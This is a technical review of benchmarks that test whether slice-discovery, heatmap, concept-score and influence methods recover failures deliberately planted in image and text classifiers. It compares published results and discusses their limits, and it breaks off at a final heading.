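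They then made two copies of each image, one showing only the central object and the other only the object at the edge. The network was still right every time on the edge objects, but only half the time on the central ones, which is no better than guessing. A heatmap that highlighted only the edge objects would have been correct about this network, but it would have missed half of the features that the answer key listed as relevant.

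Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects. The test doesn't quite prove this, because images with a missing object are unlike the training images, and the network may treat them differently. A more convincing test would pair the central object from one class with the edge object from the other and check which one determines the network's answer. The example does show that the edge objects alone were enough for perfect accuracy, so perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the network used the rest of the image.

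Their solution is to set the network's weights by hand. In their main test, images contain patches of several colours, and the network has to say which colour covers the most pixels. It first detects the colours and then counts the pixels of each. The detector uses only standard network operations, chiefly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. To check whether a whole number x is greater than i, it computes

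G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. To check whether x is exactly N, it computes

E(x, N) = ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N))

For example, 5 is greater than 4 but not greater than 5, so E(5, 5) = 1. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The detector adds the results of the three checks, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour.

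Because the researchers built every step, they know what a correct heatmap looks like. Pixels of the winning colour count equally in favour of the answer, pixels in patches of other colours count against it, and the background doesn't matter. One of these networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, about the size of a small trained network.

Zhang and colleagues also used the design to examine tests that judge a heatmap by deleting or inserting its highest-scored pixels. They built one network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked heatmap methods by these tests and measured how well each ranking correlated with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

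| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Inserting pixels | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Inserting pixels became useless for ranking the explanation methods once the network reacted unpredictably. This would have been very hard to show without knowing the correct heatmaps, and it supports the old worry that such tests partly measure how a model handles strange images.

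Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built network differs from a trained one, so they use it only to expose bad methods. If a heatmap method fails on a network this simple, people shouldn't assume that it works on networks in general. A method that passes may still fail on a trained network, whose features are rarely as simple as a count of coloured pixels.

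## Scoring methods that find and describe failing slices

Once a model has the planted failure, researchers can run a slice discovery method on held-out data and compare the groups it returns with the planted slice. The groups rarely match the slice exactly, so researchers have to decide how close a group must be to count as a match.

### The scores

Two basic scores compare one proposed group with one planted slice. Precision is the share of the group that lies in the slice, and recall is the share of the slice that lies in the group.

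Eyuboglu and colleagues use precision-at-10. For each proposed group, the method ranks the test images by how well they fit the group. The score is the share of the top ten that lie in the planted slice, taken from the best-scoring group. This sensibly reflects what a user would see, since few people look through hundreds of images, but it doesn't measure whether the method found the rest of the slice.

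Plumb and colleagues want to know whether a method found the whole slice, so they score it as follows:

1. A group belongs to a planted slice if its precision is at least λₚ, which they set to 0.8 for drawn scenes.
2. They pool all groups that belong to the slice. The slice counts as found if the pool's recall is at least λᵣ, also 0.8.
3. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the method found.
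4. The false discovery rate is the share of proposed groups that belong to no planted slice.

Pooling lets a method split a slice without penalty. If the method returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", a user can work out that the model fails on zebras.

Suppose the planted slice has 100 images and a method proposes three groups, with no image in more than one of them:

| Group | Images | Images in the slice | Precision | Recall |
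|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A and B belong to the slice and together contain 81 of its 100 images, so the slice counts as found and the discovery rate is 1. C's ten images don't count because its precision is too low. C is therefore a false group, and one false group out of three gives a false discovery rate of 0.33. Plumb and colleagues, however, count only the first groups in the list needed to reach the discovery rate, so if C came last, the false discovery rate would be 0.

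The discovery rate here depends heavily on the thresholds. Raising λᵣ from 0.8 to 0.85 would lower it from 1 to 0. It would also be 0 if the method had not returned B, but precision-at-10 could still be 0.9, because nine of A's top ten images might come from the slice.

Researchers can count false discoveries only if they know every failure the model has. Suppose C's other 40 images all showed elephants at dusk, and the model did fail on those. C would then be a correct discovery with a precision of 0.8, but researchers who didn't know about that failure would count it as false.

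Some earlier evaluations used no answer key and measured only the model's error rate on each proposed group. Plumb and colleagues point out that a random handful of misclassified images would get a perfect score, even though the images have nothing in common. A high error rate can also mislead when the images do have something in common. If a model is right on 90 percent of images of zebras with people, a method could return only the other 10 percent and suggest that the model always fails on zebras with people.

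For methods that also describe the slice in words, researchers can check how high the slice's true name ranks among the candidate descriptions.

### Domino's results

Domino first uses CLIP, or a similar model for medical data, to represent each held-out example as a list of numbers. It then sorts the examples into 25 clusters, so that examples in a cluster look alike and tend to have the same label and the same prediction. Finally, it subtracts the class average from a cluster's average representation and looks for the phrase whose representation best matches the difference.

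The second step is what makes the clusters follow the model's errors. If z is an example's representation, y its label and ŷ the model's prediction, Domino fits the clusters by making this sum large across the examples:

Σⱼ P(cluster j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

With γ = 0, this would be ordinary clustering by appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which gives the labels and predictions much more weight. They then keep the clusters where labels and predictions differ most.

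In 2022, Domino identified the planted slice in 36 percent of the 1,235 settings with trained models, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the researchers also checked the descriptions, and accepted synonyms of the slice's name:

| Type of planted slice | True name ranked first | True name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlated attribute | 41.0% | 55.4% |
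| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These figures are more impressive than they look because Domino picked from thousands of phrases. For ImageNet, the list came from the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. Jain and colleagues' method, which chose from only five captions, put the right one first in 80 percent of classes.

Domino did worse than a simple baseline on photographs with a correlated attribute. The baseline groups examples by their correct label and the model's prediction, which are the cells of a confusion matrix. One group, for example, is all blond people the model classified as not blond.

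A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose 400 of 500 blond people are smiling, and a model that uses smiling as a cue misses 5 percent of the smiling people and 60 percent of the others. It then misses 20 smiling people and 60 unsmiling ones, so 75 percent of the people it misses are in the planted slice. The confusion matrix can be of little help when the slice is rare. With the same error rates and a slice of 20 images in a class of 1,000, the model misses 12 images in the slice and 49 outside it, so only about 20 percent of its errors are in the slice.

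Each of Domino's clusters starts out almost entirely within one cell of the confusion matrix, so for correlated attributes the clustering did worse than roughly where it started. These attributes account for 57 percent of the 1,235 settings, so a method's overall score depends heavily on cases where a user could do well with a simple table. The baseline doesn't describe anything, though, so the user would still have to notice that most of the missed people aren't smiling.

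Clustering helped a lot on photographs with rare slices or wrong labels. Domino's mean precision-at-10 on these photographs was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method, though all the methods used the same CLIP representations.

### Drawn scenes compared with photographs

Plumb and colleagues compared Domino with three other methods:

- *Barlow* trains a decision tree to predict the model's errors. Its inputs are features from a separate network, trained to resist small deliberate changes to images.
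- *Spotlight* searches the classifier's own representation for compact regions where the loss is high.
- *PlaneSpot*, which they introduced themselves, reduces the classifier's representation of each image to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the results. It ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors.

They tested the methods on 100 SpotCheck configurations, allowing each method to return up to ten groups. They then repeated the comparison on the COCO models that had learned the intended failures and on a smaller set of OpenImages models. They loosened the precision and recall thresholds to 0.5 each for COCO, and used 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for recall in OpenImages.

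| Method | False discovery rate, drawn scenes | Discovery rate, drawn scenes | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Every method did much worse on COCO than on drawn scenes, even though the thresholds were looser. Photographs vary in far more ways than SpotCheck's drawings, and models trained on them have other failures, which can take up some of the ten groups. Scores were higher on OpenImages than on COCO, but the OpenImages test was easier because all the slices were broad and a method needed to find only 30 percent of each.

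Plumb and colleagues warn against treating SpotCheck's discovery rates as estimates of how well a method would do on realistic images. They think SpotCheck is more useful for learning what makes slices hard to find. The trends they could check on COCO held there.

PlaneSpot came first in all three comparisons, but its lead over Domino on photographs is uncertain. On COCO, each method's standard error was 0.05, and on OpenImages PlaneSpot led by only 0.04. Domino also did better than PlaneSpot on COCO models with a single broad failure.

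Spotlight had a higher discovery rate than Domino on drawn scenes, but Domino's was higher on COCO. Plumb and colleagues suspected that this was because Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on images from the web and might represent photographs better than drawings of squares and circles. To test this, they replaced CLIP in Domino with the classifier's own representation and reran it on the drawn scenes. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

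This explains why Domino did poorly on drawings, but not why Spotlight did so badly on COCO. PlaneSpot also uses the classifier's representation but found more than three times as many COCO slices, so Spotlight's search method is probably part of the problem. In the drawn scenes, Spotlight was the only method that often left images from a missed slice out of all its groups.

Mislabelling every example in a slice may also have helped methods that use the classifier's representation, since the classifier then has to recognise the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues included rare slices and smaller shares of wrong labels in their test cases. On photographs, the classifier's representation scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP in mean precision-at-10.

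### What makes a slice hard to find

When a model had two or three planted failures instead of one, all four methods found a smaller share of the slices in drawn scenes, and their false discovery rates rose. This matters because most earlier tests planted only one failure per model, while real models can easily have several. Missing one can also do harm because fixing one failure often makes others worse, according to work cited by Plumb and colleagues.

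Much of the difficulty came from merging, where a method puts images from several planted slices into one group. If half of a group comes from one slice and half from another, its precision is 0.5 for each, so it belongs to neither. Plumb and colleagues found that between 33 and 57 percent of the images from the slices each method missed were in merged groups, with the highest share for PlaneSpot.

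In eight of the ten configurations where merging was worst, a person could easily see the planted slices as separate areas in PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps. In those eight, the representation had kept the slices apart, but the clustering merged them. This suggests that a user who looked at the map could do better than the automatic method.

On drawn scenes, every method except Spotlight also found fewer of the slices whose definitions combined more attributes. This is unsurprising, as these narrower slices contain fewer images.

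All four methods were also less likely to find a slice if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. In their last layers, image networks often average their features over all positions, which may leave little information about where an object was. Still, the classifier must have kept some of this information, or it couldn't have made the planted error. Spotlight and PlaneSpot were less sensitive to which attributes defined a slice than Barlow and Domino, which use representations from networks other than the classifier.

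### Choosing settings with the answers in hand

Each of these methods has at least one setting that its user must choose, such as γ in Domino. Plumb and colleagues tried several values on 20 separate SpotCheck configurations, and kept the value that worked best:

| Method | Setting | Lowest discovery rate in tuning | Highest discovery rate in tuning | Discovery rate in the 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
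| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Spotlight | Minimum size of a group | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Domino | Weight of labels and predictions (γ) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PlaneSpot | Weight of the classifier's confidence | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The final scores are all a little lower than the best tuning scores, as expected after picking the best of several values on a small sample. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is a bigger problem. Spotlight could lose nearly half of its discoveries with a poor setting, and someone with a real model has no list of true failures to check the settings against. The test scores therefore apply to a user who already knows the right answers for similar cases.

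A model may not have a single best setting. Two values of Spotlight's minimum size gave the same discovery rate in tuning but very different results on slices that combined five, six or seven attributes. A model with both broad and narrow failures might need both settings.

Eyuboglu and colleagues advise Domino users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the model does well on them. Users can follow this advice without an answer key, but it depends on their judgement of what looks coherent, so they may reject a real failure because they don't recognise the pattern.

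### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score higher, but researchers have tested only some of them on planted failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reports the most direct test, which used the 886 public cases from dcbench and kept only the slice with the lowest accuracy in each.

Its method looks for a group of images that have high losses and also lie close together. It represents the images with a pretrained network and links each one to its nearest neighbours. It then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that maximise

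Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the model's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours images the model gets wrong, and the second favours images with many links to each other. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. The mean precision-at-10 was:

| Method | Correlated attribute | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
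|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The new method was about 9 to 11 points better than Domino on all three types of slice, but around four in ten of the top images for rare slices were still wrong.

PlaneSpot came last here, after coming first in all three of Plumb and colleagues' comparisons. The scores measure different things, but how the failures were planted probably matters too. PlaneSpot trailed Domino by 34 points on rare slices but by only 10 on correlated attributes. This fits the idea that a classifier's representation contains plenty of information about a cue it relies on, but little about a variant it never learned to recognise. A researcher who planted failures in only one way could easily pick the wrong method.

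The results also differ on which slices are hardest to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare slices were generally harder to find than the other two types, but Domino's lowest score in the table is for correlated attributes. Keeping only the worst slice in each case may have changed the order, but nobody seems to have checked this.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* also proposes the average number of links within a group as a score that needs no answer key. On dcbench, this score ranked the methods in nearly the same order as precision. But the paper's own method is designed to maximise the number of links, which gives it an advantage on this score.

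Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) found in *PRIME* that images that share many attributes can lie far apart in a network's representation, while neighbouring images may have nothing nameable in common. This is a reason to doubt that closeness is a good measure of shared meaning. Their method therefore starts by tagging every image with words, then searches for combinations of up to about four tags on which accuracy drops sharply. It keeps a combination only if removing any one tag would give an easier set of images.

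For example, their model classified 86 percent of ape photographs correctly, but only 42 percent of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". With 100 tags, there are about four million combinations of up to four, so some will have low accuracy by chance. Rezaei and colleagues checked their findings on new photographs, and the model also did poorly on the same combinations there. This confirms that the model has these weaknesses, but their tests don't show how many others the method missed, because they didn't plant any weaknesses of their own.

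The manifold compactness paper has the same limitation in its case studies on unaltered data. In CelebA, its method returned blond men, a group on which models that recognise blond hair are known to do badly. In driving scenes, it found that a detector did badly on pedestrians at night. These findings are plausible, but the method selects images partly because the model got them wrong. To confirm the night-time finding, for example, researchers should measure accuracy on all night scenes, including those the method left out.

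GH-ESD, from Zhang and colleagues at Apple, also starts with words, but uses full descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some descriptions from general knowledge and others from captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

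On GESD, their benchmark of natural failures in object detection, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73. The best earlier method, HiBug2, had 0.63. They also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which descriptions matched the experts' list:

| Method | Descriptions proposed | Share that matched a listed failure | Share of listed failures matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

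A list of 102 descriptions is far more practical for a user than one of 3,666. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote GH-ESD's descriptions, so it may have judged them leniently.

Most of GH-ESD's success on GESD came from descriptions based on general knowledge. With only those, its precision-at-10 was 0.62, compared with 0.21 with only the caption-based ones. A language model can guess that detectors struggle with partly hidden bicycles, a common difficulty, but it would have little chance of guessing that someone had mislabelled orange striped squares on speckled backgrounds. GESD's failures are natural, so it can't reveal this weakness, but a test with arbitrary planted slices could.

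Zhang and colleagues ran one test with planted correlations. They used NICO++, a collection of photographs in which the same categories appear in different contexts, such as grass or water, and correlated categories with contexts at three strengths. The other two datasets in the table are Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, where the usual task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender.

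| Method | NICO++, 75% | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViG-FACTS | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All four methods have a perfect score on Waterbirds, so it can no longer separate them. Domino's perfect score there is also a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, since it reached at most 0.27 on NICO++. The planted cue in Waterbirds is the same in every paper, so developers know the answer while they design their methods.

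GH-ESD has a small lead on NICO++, but it had considerable help from the task description that Zhang and colleagues gave the language model. The description names all six contexts, and so includes every possible cue. Their description of Waterbirds also mentions that the birds were moved onto different backgrounds.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that reveal only their output probabilities, has had a weaker test. A language model writes a prompt, an image is generated from it, and the classifier scores the image. The language model then revises the prompt to raise the probability of a chosen class. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end chips, so the maximum of 1,000 steps takes around four hours per class. To find cues, a vision-language model describes the images that the classifier recognised most confidently. For Waterbirds, frequent descriptions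 included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this use of UNBOX only on Waterbirds and CelebA, and they didn't score how well its output matched the failing slices. Instead, they used the descriptions and CLIP to divide the training images into groups, retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the groups it found hardest, and measured its accuracy on the worst group:

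| Training | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Groups from UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Groups from LADDER, another discovery method | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| True groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The descriptions were clearly useful for repairing the classifier. But LADDER did better on Waterbirds than training with the true groups, so this score must depend on the retraining procedure as well as on how accurately a method identified the groups.

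Two methods can have the same precision and still differ widely in how much their slices help repair a model. Domino and FACTS both had a precision-at-10 of 0.90 on CelebA. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same repair procedure to each method's slices, accuracy on the worst group was 83 percent with Domino and 60 percent with FACTS.

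## Testing heatmaps, concept scores and training-example explanations

Slice discovery methods return groups of images, but heatmaps, concept scores and lists of influential training examples don't. Each of these three can show only some kinds of failure, so a test is fair only if the method could in principle give the right answer.

### What each kind of explanation can express

A heatmap can highlight a watermark in a photograph, but it can't show that the training data lacked beavers. If the model misclassifies a photograph of a beaver, a heatmap can at most show which parts of the photograph led to the wrong answer. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more limits. Some features, such as an image's overall brightness, have no location for a heatmap to highlight. And when a heatmap highlights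 an object, it doesn't show whether the model used the object's colour, shape or another property.

Concept scores can cover brightness and colour, but only if someone thinks of testing them. The best-known method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity on images of the concept from its activity on other images. The classifier's weights v give a direction for the concept. If a is the network's activity on an image and hₖ(a) its output for class k, the sensitivity is

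∇hₖ(a) · v

This is how fast the output for the class rises as the activity moves in the direction of the concept.

The direct way to find influential training examples is to retrain the model without each one in turn. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, this is usually impractical, so influence functions estimate the effect of giving training example i slightly more weight on the loss for test example t:

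−∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

The gradients measure how the loss on each example changes with the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, a training example has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the loss on the test example.

| Planted failure | Heatmap | Concept score | Influential training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
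| Cue in one place, such as a watermark | Can highlight it | Can detect it if the user tests for it | Can list training images that contain it |
| Cue across the whole image, such as a tint | Has no particular place to highlight | Can detect it if the user tests for it | Can list training images that contain it |
| Missing or rare variant | Can't show the gap | Can't show the gap | May hint at the gap |
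| Wrong labels | Can't show them | Can't show them | Can list the mislabelled images |

Inserted cues are therefore a fair way to test heatmaps, and wrong labels are a fair way to test lists of training examples. None of these explanation methods directly shows a gap in the data, though a list full of squirrels for a misclassified beaver may hint at one.

### Forcing the model to use the planted feature

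A model may ignore an inserted watermark if it can get the answer from the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the rest of the image less informative:

1. They take images from two classes and keep each label with probability r. Otherwise they swap it.
2. They alter each image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive.
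3. They train a model and check its accuracy on test images that they altered in the same way.

A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50 percent when r = 0.5. It might score higher by luck on a finite test set, but the chance of guessing 95 percent of 200 labels correctly is negligible, so a model with such high accuracy must be using the watermark.

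A heatmap can also be correct when it highlights a region where a feature is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could recognise negative images by the lack of a watermark at the top, so a heatmap that highlights the empty top would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct every region that any of the alterations could affect. They also found that the dog and bird images in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* did not guarantee that a model would rely on the background, because a network trained on them was highly accurate on either the animal or the background alone.

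The argument proves that the model uses the altered region, but not that it uses nothing else. One of the alterations darkens the centre of the image. A dark centre could also come from a dark bird or a photograph taken at dusk, and the model can better tell which by comparing the centre with its surroundings. The surroundings then affect the prediction, although they carry no information about the label by themselves. Zhou and colleagues expect nearly 100 percent of a heatmap's scores to fall in the altered region, which is reasonable for a watermark but probably a little strict for changes in brightness, blur or hue.

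One study tested five heatmap methods on photographs of easily confused bird species. It trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, each with one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted hues, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Seventy networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. The best method was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to what each adds in combination with others. On average, SHAP put 69 percent of its scores in the altered region, which covered 40 percent of the image and would have received 40 percent of the scores in a random heatmap.

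The methods found watermarks more easily when the evidence was a watermark's presence rather than its absence. This makes sense for LIME, which can hide a watermark but can't add one. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with cues they would otherwise overlook.

In a further test, Zhou and colleagues raised r, so that the bird itself also became informative. They used Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit, to work out how much the altered region should receive. A feature's credit is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to everything else. For a perfect model with two equally common classes:

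- On its own, the altered region raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, so it adds 0.5.
- The rest of the image gives an accuracy of at most r, so the altered region adds at least 1 − r to it.
- The average is at least (1.5 − r)/2. The total credit is 0.5, so the region's share is at least 1.5 − r.

With r = 0.8, the altered region should get at least 70 percent of the credit, but many heatmaps gave it less. Even the scores from SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, followed the expected decline only for watermarks. This comparison is looser than the one with r = 0.5 because the formula divides credit for accuracy across the dataset, while a heatmap divides credit for a single prediction.

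Zhou and colleagues built a dataset of beer reviews in which only the articles could predict the label. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They tested attention weights, which some researchers read as explanations. A network with over 97 percent accuracy gave the articles only 8.6 percent of its attention, barely better than chance, since they made up 7.9 percent of the text. However, the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" before it.

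They also tested rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those words alone. These models selected the right words almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, and the models often also selected articles from the other half.

### When the model follows a more complex rule

A real model may combine several features. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test heatmaps on such models. Its images are 64 pixels wide and high, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 possible combinations. The researchers label them according to one of seven rules, including:

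- Simple: answer yes if there is a large box.
- Complex: answer yes if both boxes are there.
- Complex: if there is a small box, answer yes only if there is also a large one. If there is no small box, answer yes if the letter is B.

They then checked that the network was nearly always right on new images of every combination, including images that differed in only one object. This is stronger evidence than high average accuracy because a network following a different rule would get some combinations wrong.

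Kim and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods, some in several versions. They counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects. With the two simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. But scores dropped when irrelevant objects were also visible, even with the same rule.

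Every method did worse on the five complex rules. No method succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, except one on the two-box rule. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, was among the best, but it highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from its heatmaps which rule the network followed.

Part of the difficulty may come from absent objects. If a network uses the letter because there is no small box, the box's absence is part of the reason, but a heatmap can't highlight a box that isn't in the image. Absent objects can't explain every failure, though, because under one rule all the methods clearly failed on images that contained both relevant boxes.

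The black background also made the task easier than real use. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score was far below the threshold, even with the simple rules.

### Heatmaps compared with edge detection

A heatmap can match the answer key without revealing anything about the model. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) therefore compared 16 heatmap methods with four baselines that do not use the model: random scores, the image itself and two edge-detection filters.

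The images showed T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a noisy background, and the answer key listed the pixels of the figures. The four tasks ranged from figures in fixed places to figures that moved and rotated. The researchers used only networks with at least 80 percent accuracy. With smoothed background noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the heatmap methods on the moving figures and on a task that depended on the combination of both figures.

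Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on noise where every pixel varied independently. Clark, Wilming and Haufe attribute this to suppressors, features that say nothing about the label but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose a pixel in the figure has the value s + n, where s is the signal and n is noise, and a background pixel next to it has the value n. The model can recover the signal by subtraction:

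(s + n) − n = s

The model needs the background pixel for the subtraction, but *XAI-TRIS* counts it as an error if a heatmap highlights this pixel, because the pixel on its own has no statistical link to the label. Some of these supposed errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of the networks. But the edge filters' success is still a problem for anyone who takes a good-looking heatmap as evidence about a model.

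A newer experiment avoids much of this ambiguity by comparing models that learned different things about the same cue. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in the last, none did. The table gives each network's AUC, multiplied by 100:

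| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly relied on the watermark, and those in the second row hardly did, so a useful heatmap should distinguish the two groups. The researchers ran five heatmap methods and measured the average score in the watermark's area relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45 percent of the variation in this measure, while the watermark's link to the label in training explained at most 3 percent.

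A user would therefore see a highlighted watermark whether or not the model used it. This casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, in which a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That model may have used the watermark, but the heatmap might have looked much the same if it hadn't.

Some of the highlighting was correct for the networks trained without watermarks, because they did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared. The researchers also discarded the sign of the scores, which might have shown whether a network treated the watermark as evidence for a dog. These points weaken the result somewhat, but they don't explain why the heatmaps highlighted the watermark so strongly for networks whose accuracy it barely affected. One possible explanation is that those networks had to process the watermark to recognize what was behind it.

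### Changing gendered words

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on text in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, for instance by changing "she" to "he" or "they". The model had to identify which version it was given. The versions differ only in the words that gender changes, so a model that ignored those words would be right only a third of the time. The fine-tuned variants of BERT, a 2018 language model, were right at least 90 percent of the time, so they must have used the changed words.

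The score is the share of a heatmap's total that falls on the changed words. Integrated Gradients did best on the BERT models, and LIME was also among the better methods. When the researchers changed only the words for the sentence's subject, most methods scored below 0.25. No method on BERT matched a baseline that ignores the model and measures how strongly each word is associated with the label across the dataset.

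Heatmaps scored much higher on a small network trained only on these sentences than on BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT's earlier training on text with gender stereotypes affected its heatmaps. In support of this, scores improved when they retrained BERT's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the start of the network. The comparison with the small network is weaker evidence, because heatmap methods may work better on networks with one layer.

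### In defence of heatmaps

Despite these results, heatmaps can contain information about models. Many methods passed SMERF's simple tests, and SHAP did much better than chance on Zhou and colleagues' altered photographs. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on detectors of AI-generated images but limits its conclusion to that task. It notes that several methods beat a random baseline in a careful comparison on ordinary object classification.

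A low score can also mean that the answer key is wrong about what the model uses. An accurate heatmap for the AttributionLab network that ignored the central objects would have looked incomplete, because it would have left those objects out. Clark, Wilming and Haufe acknowledge this problem, so their scores penalize missed pixels less than wrongly highlighted ones. GECOBench similarly gives full marks to a heatmap that puts all its weight on only one of two changed words.

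To make the ground truth for heatmap tests more reliable, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes are unrelated to the label, so the model has no reason to use them as a cue, but it could still use only part of a shape.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure what the model uses. They remove a component S of the input x and record how much the output f changes:

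g = f(x) − f(x without S)

They generate the data themselves, so they can remove a component without making the rest look unnatural. They tested nine methods on three kinds of data (black-and-white images, tables and time series) and still found significant limitations. Their answer key is based on the model's actual behaviour, which is an improvement, but it has the same weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in deletion tests. If either of two features is enough for a "yes", both would get an importance of zero.

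### Finding mislabelled training examples

Wrong labels are a natural test for methods that rank training examples. *Integrated Influence* (2025) took 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed 10 percent of the labels at random. It ranked the images by self-influence, which is how much an image affects the model's loss on that same image. All the methods compared had similar AUCs, and the paper's own method had the highest.

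Self-influence works here because few similar images share a single mislabelled image's wrong label, so the model learns that label mainly from the image itself. A planted failure would be harder to find this way. If researchers mislabel every barn, the model learns the wrong label from all of them, and removing one changes little. Success with random errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a mislabelled variant.

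*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested whether the most influential training examples belonged to the same class as the test example. On all three of its benchmarks, influence functions did worse than comparing the model's internal representations of the examples. The test assumes that examples from the same class should matter most, which is plausible but not known to be true of the model. The assumption would be wrong for a model that relies on a cue shared by several classes.

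### When the user doesn't know what to look for

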